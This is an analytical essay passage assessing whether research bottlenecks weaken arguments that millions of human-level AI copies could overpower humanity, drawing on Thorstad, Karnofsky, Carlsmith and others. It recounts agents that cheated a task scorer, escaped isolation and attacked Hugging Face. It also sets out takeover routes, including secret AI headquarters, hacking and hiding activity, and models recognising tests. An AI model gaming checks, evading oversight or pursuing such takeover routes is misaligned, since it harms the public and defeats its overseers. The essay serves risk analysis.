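Trammell argues that duplicated work and shared blind spots limit what a growing population of AI researchers can achieve, which is one objection to an intelligence explosion. If so, the same problems might also limit what a large hostile group of the same copies could achieve together.

The July agents had both. Their main coordinator reported "too many duplicate efforts", and agents overwrote one another's work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another mistakenly posted under the wrong name, which set off an unwanted action.

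Their shared mistake did more harm. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, the agents had a way to cheat that would have worked on every task. They thought it would fail, because a paper about the test had led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days on elaborate schemes to get past one, and one of those schemes led to the attack on Hugging Face. People who had read the same paper might have made the same mistake, and the agents could not easily test their belief, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. But a more varied group might have questioned the belief sooner.

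So the analogy holds where the hostile copies need a discovery, such as a new weapon or a single plan that everything else depends on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that output on one research problem rises with the square root of the number of copies. Then 20 million copies would achieve only as much as about 4,500 researchers who never duplicated work. That loss is severe, but 4,500 skilled researchers would still be a formidable team.

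The limit fails where the work divides into separate jobs. A second stolen bank account or compromised company is as useful to an attacker as the first, so 20 million copies spread across different targets could do close to 20 million workers' worth of damage. How much the limit protects people therefore depends on whether defeating humanity is more like solving one hard problem or doing many ordinary jobs at once.

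An intelligence explosion also requires more coordination than an attack does. For progress to keep accelerating, the ability to use many researchers at once must keep improving as their number grows rapidly. A hostile group has to coordinate well enough only once, at whatever size it has reached by then, and it only has to coordinate better than its human opponents, who also duplicate work and get in one another's way.

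Hostile copies do have a harder time coordinating than a company's own AI researchers, because they have to organise in secret. The researchers can use whatever tools and channels the company provides. The July agents had to pass messages through a system built for something else, and for days they had no way to prove who had written what. Large groups are also easier to detect. In early July, before the main board existed, agents' activity on that system grew so heavy that it caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day.

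Shared blind spots could also help defenders, since a trap that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others. This advantage shrinks if the defenders use the same model to design the trap, because they may then overlook the same things as the attackers. Developers may also reduce the advantage unintentionally. Trammell expects them to train variety into the copies to improve their research, and that variety would also make a hostile group harder to fool.

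## Could human-level copies overpower humanity?

Millions of human-level copies could want to overpower humanity, work well together and still lose. According to the sufficiency premise, they would have the means to win permanently, even though none of them is much more able than a person. Winning involves weapons, factories and power stations as well as computers, so the objections about slow experiments and slow construction matter more to this premise than to claims about an AI's aims.

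### What would have to be shown

To clear Thorstad's hurdle about power, defenders of the human-level argument must show how ordinary means, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons, would together cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad complains that Carlsmith, for example, argues only briefly that such abilities could permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

Thorstad also stresses how large the predicted catastrophe is. He writes that experts increasingly agree that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe. Showing that rogue AI systems could crash financial markets, manipulate people or misfire weapons is therefore not enough to show that they could cause one.

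The nuclear comparison is a good test of claims about extinction but a weaker test of claims about loss of control. After a nuclear war, nobody would be working to stop the survivors from rebuilding. Carlsmith remarks that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas AI systems that seek power would resist efforts to stop them. Such systems could end human control while doing far less damage than a nuclear war, but only if they kept power permanently, which no human empire has done.

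Three outcomes are easy to confuse: a large disaster, in which many people die or economies collapse but humanity recovers; a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but can never again decide their own future; and extinction. Only the last two are existential catastrophes, and evidence that AI could cause a large disaster isn't evidence that it could cause either.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, similarly distinguish "prepotent" AI systems from "unsurvivable" ones. A prepotent system would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. An unsurvivable system would bring about conditions in which humans cannot live. They argue that a prepotent system could easily become unsurvivable. People need air, water, food and temperatures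 within narrow limits, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars, so many large changes to the planet would kill people as a side effect. This is a plausible route from loss of control to extinction, provided that the systems keep changing the planet and don't care about people. The argument doesn't show that human-level copies could become prepotent.

Critch and Krueger think that a system could become unstoppable without general human-level intelligence. They compare it to a virus, which can kill a much more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. But a virus makes its copies out of the host's own cells, while AI copies need advanced chips from a few highly specialised factories, a physical constraint that a virus doesn't face.

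### Strength in numbers

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if everyone could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which covers both extinction and loss of control. He argues mainly from population and resources. If each AI copy can earn as much as a highly paid person, a huge population of copies could build a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He finds it hard to see how people could be safe from opponents who matched them in skill and outnumbered them.

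One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the copies. They would first need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could run servers and factories without fear of a shutdown. He suggests that people might rent property for them, persuaded by money, lies or threats. Copies might also appear to work for a company while using its servers for themselves, or a government might protect them in return for help. From there, they could earn money, expand and arm themselves until they could deter an attack, much as small countries deter larger ones. He admits that the details are speculative, and relies more on the general idea that so many skilled workers would find some way to do it.

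His argument is weaker at the start than it looks, because by the more recent estimates, the copies one company could run would have to multiply before they could rival humanity in numbers.

His comparison with a hostile population on another planet is also misleading. Those people would have their own farms, mines and power stations, and nobody on Earth could switch those people off. The copies would start with none of these, and would run on machines owned by the people they meant to defeat. The comparison therefore leaves out the stage when the copies would be most vulnerable.

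The copies' earnings might also grow more slowly than their number. A company that suddenly had a million new researchers would have to find useful work for them, organise them and check what they produced. A research result often earns little until someone has designed, manufactured and tested a product and obtained approval to sell it. Copies that wrote software or traded in financial markets would avoid most of these delays, but they would soon compete with one another.

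Karnofsky's scenario also largely leaves out governments, which would be unlikely to ignore a company with such a workforce. Rival states might fight over chips, sabotage one another's laboratories or move their AI research to guarded sites with independent power supplies. The copies would then face more watchful opponents. But a site hardened against foreign attack would also be difficult for anyone else to shut down. The copies would not need to trick anyone into providing a headquarters, because people would already have built one for their own reasons.

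The number of copies matters less than what they have access to. A few thousand people in the right offices can take over a state that a hundred million people without access to anything important could not.

### Ordinary ways to gain power

Carlsmith examined in 2021 how AI systems might gain power, and what could stop them. The table summarises part of his list.

| Means | What it could provide | What limits it |
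|---|---|---|
| Improving their own abilities | Skills the systems lack | Computing power, data, and trial and error in the real world |
| Secrecy | Time before people react | Monitoring, and the visible facilities that research and manufacturing require |
| Hacking | Computers, money, control of automated equipment | The security defences of the time |
| Computing power | More copies, or faster ones | Demand from other users, and chip factories that cost billions of dollars |
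| Money | Goods, services and influence | The systems' starting position, and competition |
| Automated infrastructure | Physical action without human workers | How much of the world's equipment runs without people |

He adds human labour, and Thorstad's summary also lists coordination, social influence and the destructive power that comes from access to weapons.

Carlsmith does not claim that these would ensure success, and writes that going from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. A system that outperforms the best individual people may still be no match for the best human organisations, which would have advanced technology of their own, including AI systems that do what the organisations want. A hacker's success depends on the defences as well as the hacker's skill, and defences may be much better by the time such systems exist than they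 were in 2021.

The objections to an intelligence explosion apply to only some of these methods. Slow research and scarce experiment compute would hold back systems trying to improve their own abilities, and slow construction would limit their supply of chips and robots. But copies could use the abilities they already had to steal money, hide what they were doing or win over allies. This would give them resources and access, though not yet control over a country or its industry.

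To explain how humanity as a whole could lose, Carlsmith describes a world in which nearly all the most capable AI systems are seeking power and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. He considers the human position in such a world "tenuous", even if no single system is in charge. Chimpanzees are powerless beside humans even though no single person rules the world. This is persuasive about that world, but people would already have handed over most of the economy by then, so his argument relies less on copies seizing power than on people giving it away first.

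### New inventions or existing authority

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that what a system can do in the world depends more on its access than on its intelligence. The paper gives the example of a person of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and can do enormous harm without understanding economics, engineering or public health.

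Luuk divides a system's competence into three ingredients, each with a score from 0 to 1. Intelligence (I) is skill at choosing ideas that turn out to be right, given what the system already knows. Knowledge (K) is the relevant, tested information it can use. Control (C) is the range of actions that its permissions, tools and physical access let it carry out. They combine as follows:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

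The terms stand for making discoveries, following known procedures, and simply using authority. Every term contains control (C), so halving control always halves competence. Halving intelligence reduces competence by at most a sixth, reaching a sixth only when intelligence and knowledge both start at 1. But Luuk built this ranking of control above intelligence into the formula, so the formula clarifies the argument without adding evidence for it. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device, not a calibrated law.

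Luuk then distinguishes three routes to a sudden catastrophe:

- *Existing means.* Something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and the AI only has to get past the people or systems that authorise its use.
- *Digital escalation.* The AI gains decisive power entirely through computer systems, where it can try many things quickly.
- *New physical technology.* The AI has to invent something, which requires experiments in the real world.

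The objection about slow physical processes is strongest against the route through new technology. A superintelligence could think of a promising theory instantly and still have to wait to find out whether it was true. Luuk mentions the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Manufacturing adds further delay, because a weapon that works as a prototype still has to be produced in quantity.

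Luuk asks whether a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe within minutes or weeks, and counts anything that takes months or years as slow. But the argument that human-level copies could overpower humanity doesn't require them to do it that quickly. Slow experiments therefore protect people from a hostile group of copies only if people use the extra time to stop it.

The other two routes require little or no new science. Diminishing returns to AI research would not prevent a copy from misusing a password, and a shortage of chip factories would not stop an official from approving a request that looked genuine. The risk on these routes depends on how much authority people give AI systems and how easily the systems can get more.

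### A simulation of the routes

Luuk tested these ideas with a computer simulation. An agent works through 100 possible discoveries, some of which it can test only after making others. In the harder versions, nine useless ideas are mixed in for every real one. At each step, the "regular" agent picks the best available idea 10% of the time and the superintelligent agent does so 90% of the time. Otherwise, they pick at random. Each test takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. In some versions, ten important discoveries are behind authorisation barriers, which make those tests take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one.

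The table shows the average time an agent needed to make all the progress it could, starting with a tenth of the discoveries already made.

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, no barriers | 90 | 10.5 |
| Digital, with barriers | 146 | 51.5 |
| Physical, no barriers | 8,753 | 979 |
| Physical, with barriers | 10,093 | 1,846 |

Even an agent that always picked the best available idea needed 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This gap of about 95-fold largely reflects Luuk's choice to make physical tests take 100 times as long. The simulation shows that intelligence cannot remove a fixed waiting time, but it is not evidence of how long real experiments take.

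Intelligence also had a limited effect. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, an agent that picks the best one with probability β finds a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. When useful ideas are very rare, the ratio of the two agents' probabilities approaches 0.9 divided by 0.1, so the superintelligent agent can work at most about nine times as fast. Its advantage was even smaller when the agents started with 70 percent of the discoveries and had no useless ideas to sort through. In that case, the regular agent took 22 units and the superintelligent one took 12.

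The simulation has a single agent testing one idea at a time, so it leaves out the main strength of human-level copies, which is that they can test many ideas at once. Luuk accepts that where tests are cheap and fast, this would work well and intelligence would matter less. A thousand regular agents testing different ideas would almost certainly find a useful one in the first round. That mainly takes computing power in a digital setting, but in a physical setting it takes a thousand laboratories, and Luuk points out that running tests in parallel often doesn't shorten the wait for the decisive ones. Large numbers can therefore make up for ordinary intelligence far more easily on the digital route than through new technology.

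In the digital setting, barriers slowed the superintelligent agent nearly fivefold and the regular agent only 1.6-fold, so Luuk concludes that they are particularly effective against superintelligence. But in absolute terms they delayed the regular agent more, by 56 units compared with 41. Its proportional slowdown was smaller only because it was already slow.

The more serious problem is that nobody in the simulation can get around a barrier. The agent waits out each delay and never steals a password or fools the person who gives approval. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, had already found a way to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. Luuk accepts that where everything is digital and no independent physical check exists, a system could act before anyone responded, and therefore recommends requirements such as physical keys and approval by several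 people. The simulation also leaves out competition between developers, which might tempt them to remove slow checks, and better instruments, which might shorten experiments.

### Who would keep the machines running?

Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. Chips eventually fail, and replacing them takes mines, chemical plants and factories in many countries. People still do most of this physical work, so if the copies killed everyone now, the machines they run on would soon stop.

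An AI system that needs to keep running to achieve its aims has to keep people alive until robots can replace them. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, most aims require a system to keep running, so this is a strong reason to doubt early extinction. The exceptions are systems that aim only for some immediate result and systems that cause a disaster by mistake.

Replacing human workers means building an enormous number of robots and the factories to make them. The objection about physical processes applies almost fully here, because a robot economy would need the same mines, factories and power supplies that Thorstad doubts AI could speed up overnight. But the copies might not have to build it in secret. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI powerful, because it is profitable, and to put AI in control of vehicles, robots and weapons as they do so. The physical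 bottlenecks would then protect people only for as long as ordinary companies took to automate physical work.

The copies' dependence on people is a weaker protection against loss of control. Rulers have always depended on the people they ruled, and have used wages, laws and threats to keep them working. Copies with money could pay technicians, many of whom might not know who their employer was. People would also come to depend on the copies. Once the copies ran hospitals, payments and food deliveries, shutting them down could kill many people, so governments would hesitate to do it.

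Still, keeping control permanently would be much harder than gaining it. As long as the machines needed human technicians, the copies would have to make sure that no later generation of technicians ever cut the power or refused to work. Karnofsky's headquarters would solve this problem only if it could produce electricity, make chips and carry out repairs without human help. Until then, a takeover could be a terrible disaster without being an existential catastrophe.

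### How human is human-level AI?

The human-level argument assumes that each copy is about as able as a skilled person, but AI abilities develop unevenly. By the time a system can do a skilled person's whole job, including the parts that are hardest for AI, it will probably be far better than people at the parts that are easiest for AI. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help, although the network had no active defenders. Yet weeks earlier, Epoch AI had found that no leading model met its standard for an employee.

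A population of exactly human-level copies may therefore never exist. Carlsmith's version of the argument allows for uneven abilities. Critch and Krueger likewise prefer to look for specific dangerous abilities, such as persuading whole nations or outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, rather than wait for superintelligence.

Thorstad's challenge is easier to answer if the copies' abilities are uneven. If the copies are much better than people at hacking, the people defending against them can't assume that they face millions of ordinary criminals. Such an ability doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because ordinary training has already produced systems that are better at some tasks than at others.

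Anyone who relies on superhuman hacking also gives up Karnofsky's more modest claim, that AI could defeat humanity even if it had no abilities beyond the human range. They have to show that this ability matters enough and that defenders won't have it too. A company can use the same model to find and repair its own security flaws. Great skill at hacking doesn't make a system better at running a power station or persuading an army to change sides. Defenders might be able to exploit whatever the copies were still bad at.

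### Losing control without an attack

Some writers describe catastrophes in which AI never launches an attack. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

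She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Cyberattacks then cut off electricity on three continents at the same time. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

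Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. This explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent, and the pandemic did not lead to an irreversible collapse. She makes a convincing case for a large disaster but a much weaker one for an existential catastrophe.

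This scenario is also distinct from the human-level argument, because much of the harm comes from criminals, companies and governments that use AI for their own purposes. The AI systems don't need to share aims, work together or defeat anyone, so evidence that copies would betray one another's plots would not make the scenario less likely.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a quieter process that doesn't need a crash. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through incremental progress alone, even if no AI system is openly hostile. AI would first replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. It would also produce more and more of the culture that shapes what people want. Governments that ran on AI would have less reason to listen to citizens whose labour they no longer needed. Eventually, institutions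 would stop serving human interests, and people would no longer have the influence to change them.

This scenario avoids much of Thorstad's hurdle about power, because the AI systems don't have to win a fight. Large numbers of cheap copies would still matter, because they would make human workers unnecessary. Research bottlenecks could delay the process by keeping AI from replacing people in the most difficult jobs, and the scenario assumes AI that is better than human experts in many fields. But it doesn't require rapid progress. The outcome may not be permanent, because people who still have votes, property and physical access to the machines might be able to reverse it.

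*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both accounts for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without seriously resisting. Both accounts include feedback that makes each problem worse, but none that restrains it. People have organised against technologies that threatened them, and governments have changed course. Jedlička does not conclude that the future will be safe, because people who expect AI to transform society might start major conflicts before it does. Resistance could therefore interrupt a gradual loss of control and still cause a different disaster.

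The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that people can limit an AI system's power to affect the world even as its abilities improve. Where mistakes have serious consequences, organisations adopt new technology slowly and expect a system to work well in minor roles before they trust it with important ones. As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising it. On this view, millions of copies would not end up running the economy by default.

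This is a serious challenge to Carlsmith's picture of a world in which power-seeking systems already drive most growth. But it assumes that systems that behave well in minor roles will also behave well in major ones, and Christiano has warned that AI systems can notice when people are testing them. The July agents also gained access that nobody had meant to give them. Supervision also costs money, and a company that cuts it can undersell more careful rivals until something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. That is more likely to be true of mistakes that customers notice quickly than of a slow loss of human influence, which may never appear in any company's accounts.

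## Does slower progress give people enough time to respond?

Copies of a human-level AI would need time to gain money, allies and authority over machines, and people could use that time to stop them. If research bottlenecks rule out an intelligence explosion, people might have more time, both before human-level AI arrives and afterwards. The arrival and failed-response premises depend on how much extra time people get and how they use it.

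### When might human-level AI arrive?

Diminishing returns, scarce experiment compute and slow factories hold back human researchers as well as artificial ones. They therefore count against the arrival premise, but only by delaying human-level AI, unless it is so far off that research would stall before reaching it. Thorstad allows that falling productivity may do little harm to research that stays close to current knowledge, so a lot depends on how close today's systems are to human level.

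The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes about half the time. The horizon used to double about every seven months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 it was about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months.

This surprised even people who study the trend closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when the best model could do tasks of about five hours. She guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, a full working week. Within two months, METR had estimated 12 hours for a newer model.

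The next table shows how long it would take AI to progress from 40-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings.

| Pace of doubling | Time needed from November 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3.6 months | 20 months | mid-2028 |
| 3.6 months at first, then 20 percent longer each time | 32 months | mid-2029 |
| Every 7 months | 40 months | early 2030 |

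In the second row, research slows steadily, as critics of an intelligence explosion expect, and the delay is about a year. Chan and colleagues report a similar date for the fast case, with tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

A model that could do year-long tasks in METR's tests might still fall short of a skilled worker. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows which time horizon would let a company replace its software engineers, or whether any finite one would. The measurements have also become less reliable. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take. Cotra's 12-hour figure had an error range of 5 to 66 hours.

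A more basic problem is that the tests favour work a computer can check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

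The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similarly mixed picture. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the trend of earlier reasoning models. So there is no sign of a slowdown on that scale. But the two models at the top of the index were among the six that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

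### The forecasts, and what they rest on

The shortest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would exceed the standard for human-level AI, so their forecast implies at least the same chance of human-level AI by then.

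Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence was also open to several interpretations.

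The group's views have also changed a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast hardly changed, and even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now think has happened. However, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. Yet the speed-up they infer from METR's report came five months earlier than in that scenario.

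In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad said that much of the research the original scenario needed had not been done, and that the rest was not good enough to establish its conclusions. Lifland and colleagues released the November update quickly because they thought it was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

Several of the group's methods include no feedback from AI to AI research, so thinking an explosion impossible isn't enough reason to dismiss these dates. One method extends the recent growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs, and gives late 2027. Another extends the growth in how much staff say AI helps them, and gives mid-2028. A third assumes that AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, keeps improving at its recent rate, and gives July or September 2027. The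 full model, with feedback, gives a median of February 2027. The methods without feedback therefore put the superhuman researcher between five months and a year and a half later, though part of the difference comes from the full model's higher estimate of how good AI's research taste already is. Removing the feedback matters more for the forecast about virtually all tasks, because that forecast relies on rapid progress after AI takes over research.

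Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best sceptical case from current data. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures on the work their staff give to AI. An extrapolation from METR's tests implies that the leading models of September should have completed 27-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

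A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings. If the length of tasks that models can complete in real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would be roughly two years behind the benchmarks. Naam argues that it grows much more slowly, so the lag would be longer and increasing. But the 80 percent standard may exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that staff sometimes give models impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent, even on short ones. He also has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of its rivals.

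*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, made a more moderate forecast. It put the median date for artificial general intelligence in early 2029 and predicted that growth in task lengths would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. By November 2026 growth had not slowed. Task lengths were still doubling every 3.6 months, which matches the tenfold yearly increase the post reported.

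Trends do break, as Thorstad illustrates with a forecast from 1960. Researchers fitted a model of accelerating growth to world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect a peak of around 11 billion. The mistake was to extend the trend indefinitely. Human-level AI may require only a few more years of growth, and a trend can last that long and still break before it produces anything like a singularity.

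None of this settles whether human-level AI will arrive in 2027, in 2030 or well after that. The slow pace of AI in real offices is a better reason than diminishing returns to expect a later date, because published trends already include any diminishing returns researchers have met so far.

### Is the danger too remote to act on now?

Thorstad's hurdle about urgency applies to distant threats. Today's safety work may not fit those threats, and later generations may be better placed to handle them. His example is that the methods researchers developed for expert systems, which followed hand-written logical rules, might be largely irrelevant to today's neural networks. With luck, later generations will also have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, to spend money on.

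When Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024, surveys of AI researchers gave this argument some support. In a 2016 survey that he cites, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years. The argument is now much weaker. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, it will probably descend from today's language models, and the people now in office will have to deal with it. Even if Naam is right and progress in real work lags by several years, that delay is too short for a new generation to take over the problem.

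The hurdle still applies to parts of the problem. Someone who expects the danger to come from a robot economy, for example, could reasonably wait to see how robots develop before designing detailed rules for them. Waiting is riskier with measures that take years to set up, such as training inspectors or agreeing on a treaty.

In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad raised another difficulty, about how much reducing the risk is worth. Some people who care mainly about the very long-term future believe humanity is in a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high this century, at 10 or 20 percent, but will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more if we get through it. Their usual reason is that very advanced AI would guide us past other dangers. Thorstad answers that they need to explain how such a powerful AI would arise, and that in practice their explanation is a singularity. So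 people who no longer expect an intelligence explosion may have lost their reason to expect the risk to fall.

Reducing the risk this century does more good if later centuries are safe. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average, and halving the risk in this century alone raises that average to four and a half. If later centuries were almost perfectly safe, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent would raise the chance of an enormously long future by 10 percentage points.

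This is a good objection to claims that preventing AI catastrophe is overwhelmingly more important than everything else, but it doesn't show that the problem can wait. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent would save about 800 million people now alive, on average, whatever happened in later centuries. The case for acting soon depends more on whether the risk is close to that high and whether anything people do now would reduce it.

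### What people would gain if there were no explosion

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion would make advanced AI more dangerous. If bottlenecks prevented an explosion, people would avoid these added dangers.

The first danger is that AI would advance faster than people can adapt. This would vary by field. In computer security, AI could speed up attack and defence alike. In biology, AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Thorstad and others cite such physical delays as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If AI progress speeds up anyway, the same delays make it more dangerous because they slow the defenders.

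Lawmaking is slow too. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, about a year and a half later. If AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, it would make fifteen years' worth of progress at today's pace in that time, and the auditors would have to examine systems that nobody had in mind when they wrote the law.

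The second danger is a loss of oversight, as people do less of the research and lose the expertise to fix problems. A slower pace helps by giving engineers time to study each system before it helps to build the next. But even if progress were no faster than it is now, AI could end up writing nearly all of a company's code, and the staff would still lose their skills. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, even without an intelligence explosion.

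The third danger is that one government or company gains decisive power over the others. Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. During an explosion, a country with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rivals. If its research then runs ten times as fast as today, it can make five years of progress, at today's pace, in those six months. Without an explosion, this danger shrinks more than the other two, because it depends almost entirely on speed.

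Slower progress is less reassuring for the human-level argument than for the explosion argument, because a developer can run a large population of copies as soon as it finishes the first human-level model. Slow research gives people more time to prepare for that day and to react before the copies become much more numerous or capable, but it doesn't spread the arrival of the first few million copies over a decade.

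### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Slower growth lets other projects compete for power, as Thorstad argues in his hurdle about time, and that competition makes it harder for one AI to dominate. Karnofsky assumes in his Cold Takes post that the competing AIs would side with one another against people, but nobody has yet seen rival companies' models do so.

Slow growth makes such an alliance harder in one respect. If several developers reach human level within a year or so of one another, there will be several human-level models with different weights and perhaps different faults. They would all join an alliance only if every one had turned out hostile, or at least unwilling to help people. Even one widely used model on humanity's side would give people millions of skilled defenders.

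But faults may not be independent. Developers hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and all reward their models for high scores. If something they share makes models misaligned, having five developers gives much less protection than it seems to.

Competition also increases the number of companies where a population of hostile AIs could start. If ten companies have human-level AI instead of one, it could start at whichever is the most careless, and each company has a reason to cut back on precautions that its rivals skip. Lifland and colleagues add that if an American company built a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the training methods, and perhaps the weights. A stolen copy would narrow the gap between the two countries and would be run by people who had not built its safeguards.

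Karnofsky argues that a world with few AIs might be more dangerous in one way, because a single AI that escaped and copied itself would meet little competition for servers. If other AIs already used most of the available chips, an escaped one would have to take computing power from somebody who would notice. This protection would work even if the other AIs weren't friendly, as long as their owners wanted the computing power back.

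A balance of power therefore helps against a hostile population of human-level copies mainly to the extent that the AIs' aims differ. Slow progress allows more variety but doesn't guarantee it.

### Would anyone act on a warning?

If AI progresses slowly, people should see weaker systems misbehave before stronger ones can do lasting damage. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but doubts that people would stop the danger in time. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs, but in which people turn from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. In the future he describes, scattered incidents of AI misbehaviour don't persuade the world to stop using AI. Even when a group of AIs is visibly gathering resources and acting unethically, the full extent of the threat may be unclear.

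The events of 2026 fit his description fairly well so far. The July attack was a clear warning, and people reacted to it. Independent investigators published a detailed account within weeks. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic both released more capable models.

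Continuing may have been reasonable. The attack did limited harm, and a society that stopped using a technology after every accident would give up most of its technology. But the decision shows how warnings can become less effective, because people who have survived several incidents may expect to survive the next. There is also no warning from a system that behaves well because it recognises a test.

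Slow progress also gives people time to become dependent on AI, as Karnofsky expects them to. He refers readers to Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), in which companies and governments increasingly rely on systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of actual safety, and people slowly lose the ability to correct them. Some systems also learn to seek influence. These are useful most of the time, but a war or a natural disaster might cause many of them to fail at once, when people can no longer manage without them.

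If human-level AI had arrived suddenly in 2026, people would still have been driving most lorries and running most power stations. After ten years of slow progress, AI would be running more of these systems, so hostile copies would have far more to take over. Engineers could use those years to build manual controls and backup systems, if customers or regulators were willing to pay for them. Whether the delay helps depends on whether the use of AI grows faster than these safeguards. Companies have strong commercial reasons to add AI and weak ones to keep expensive human alternatives.

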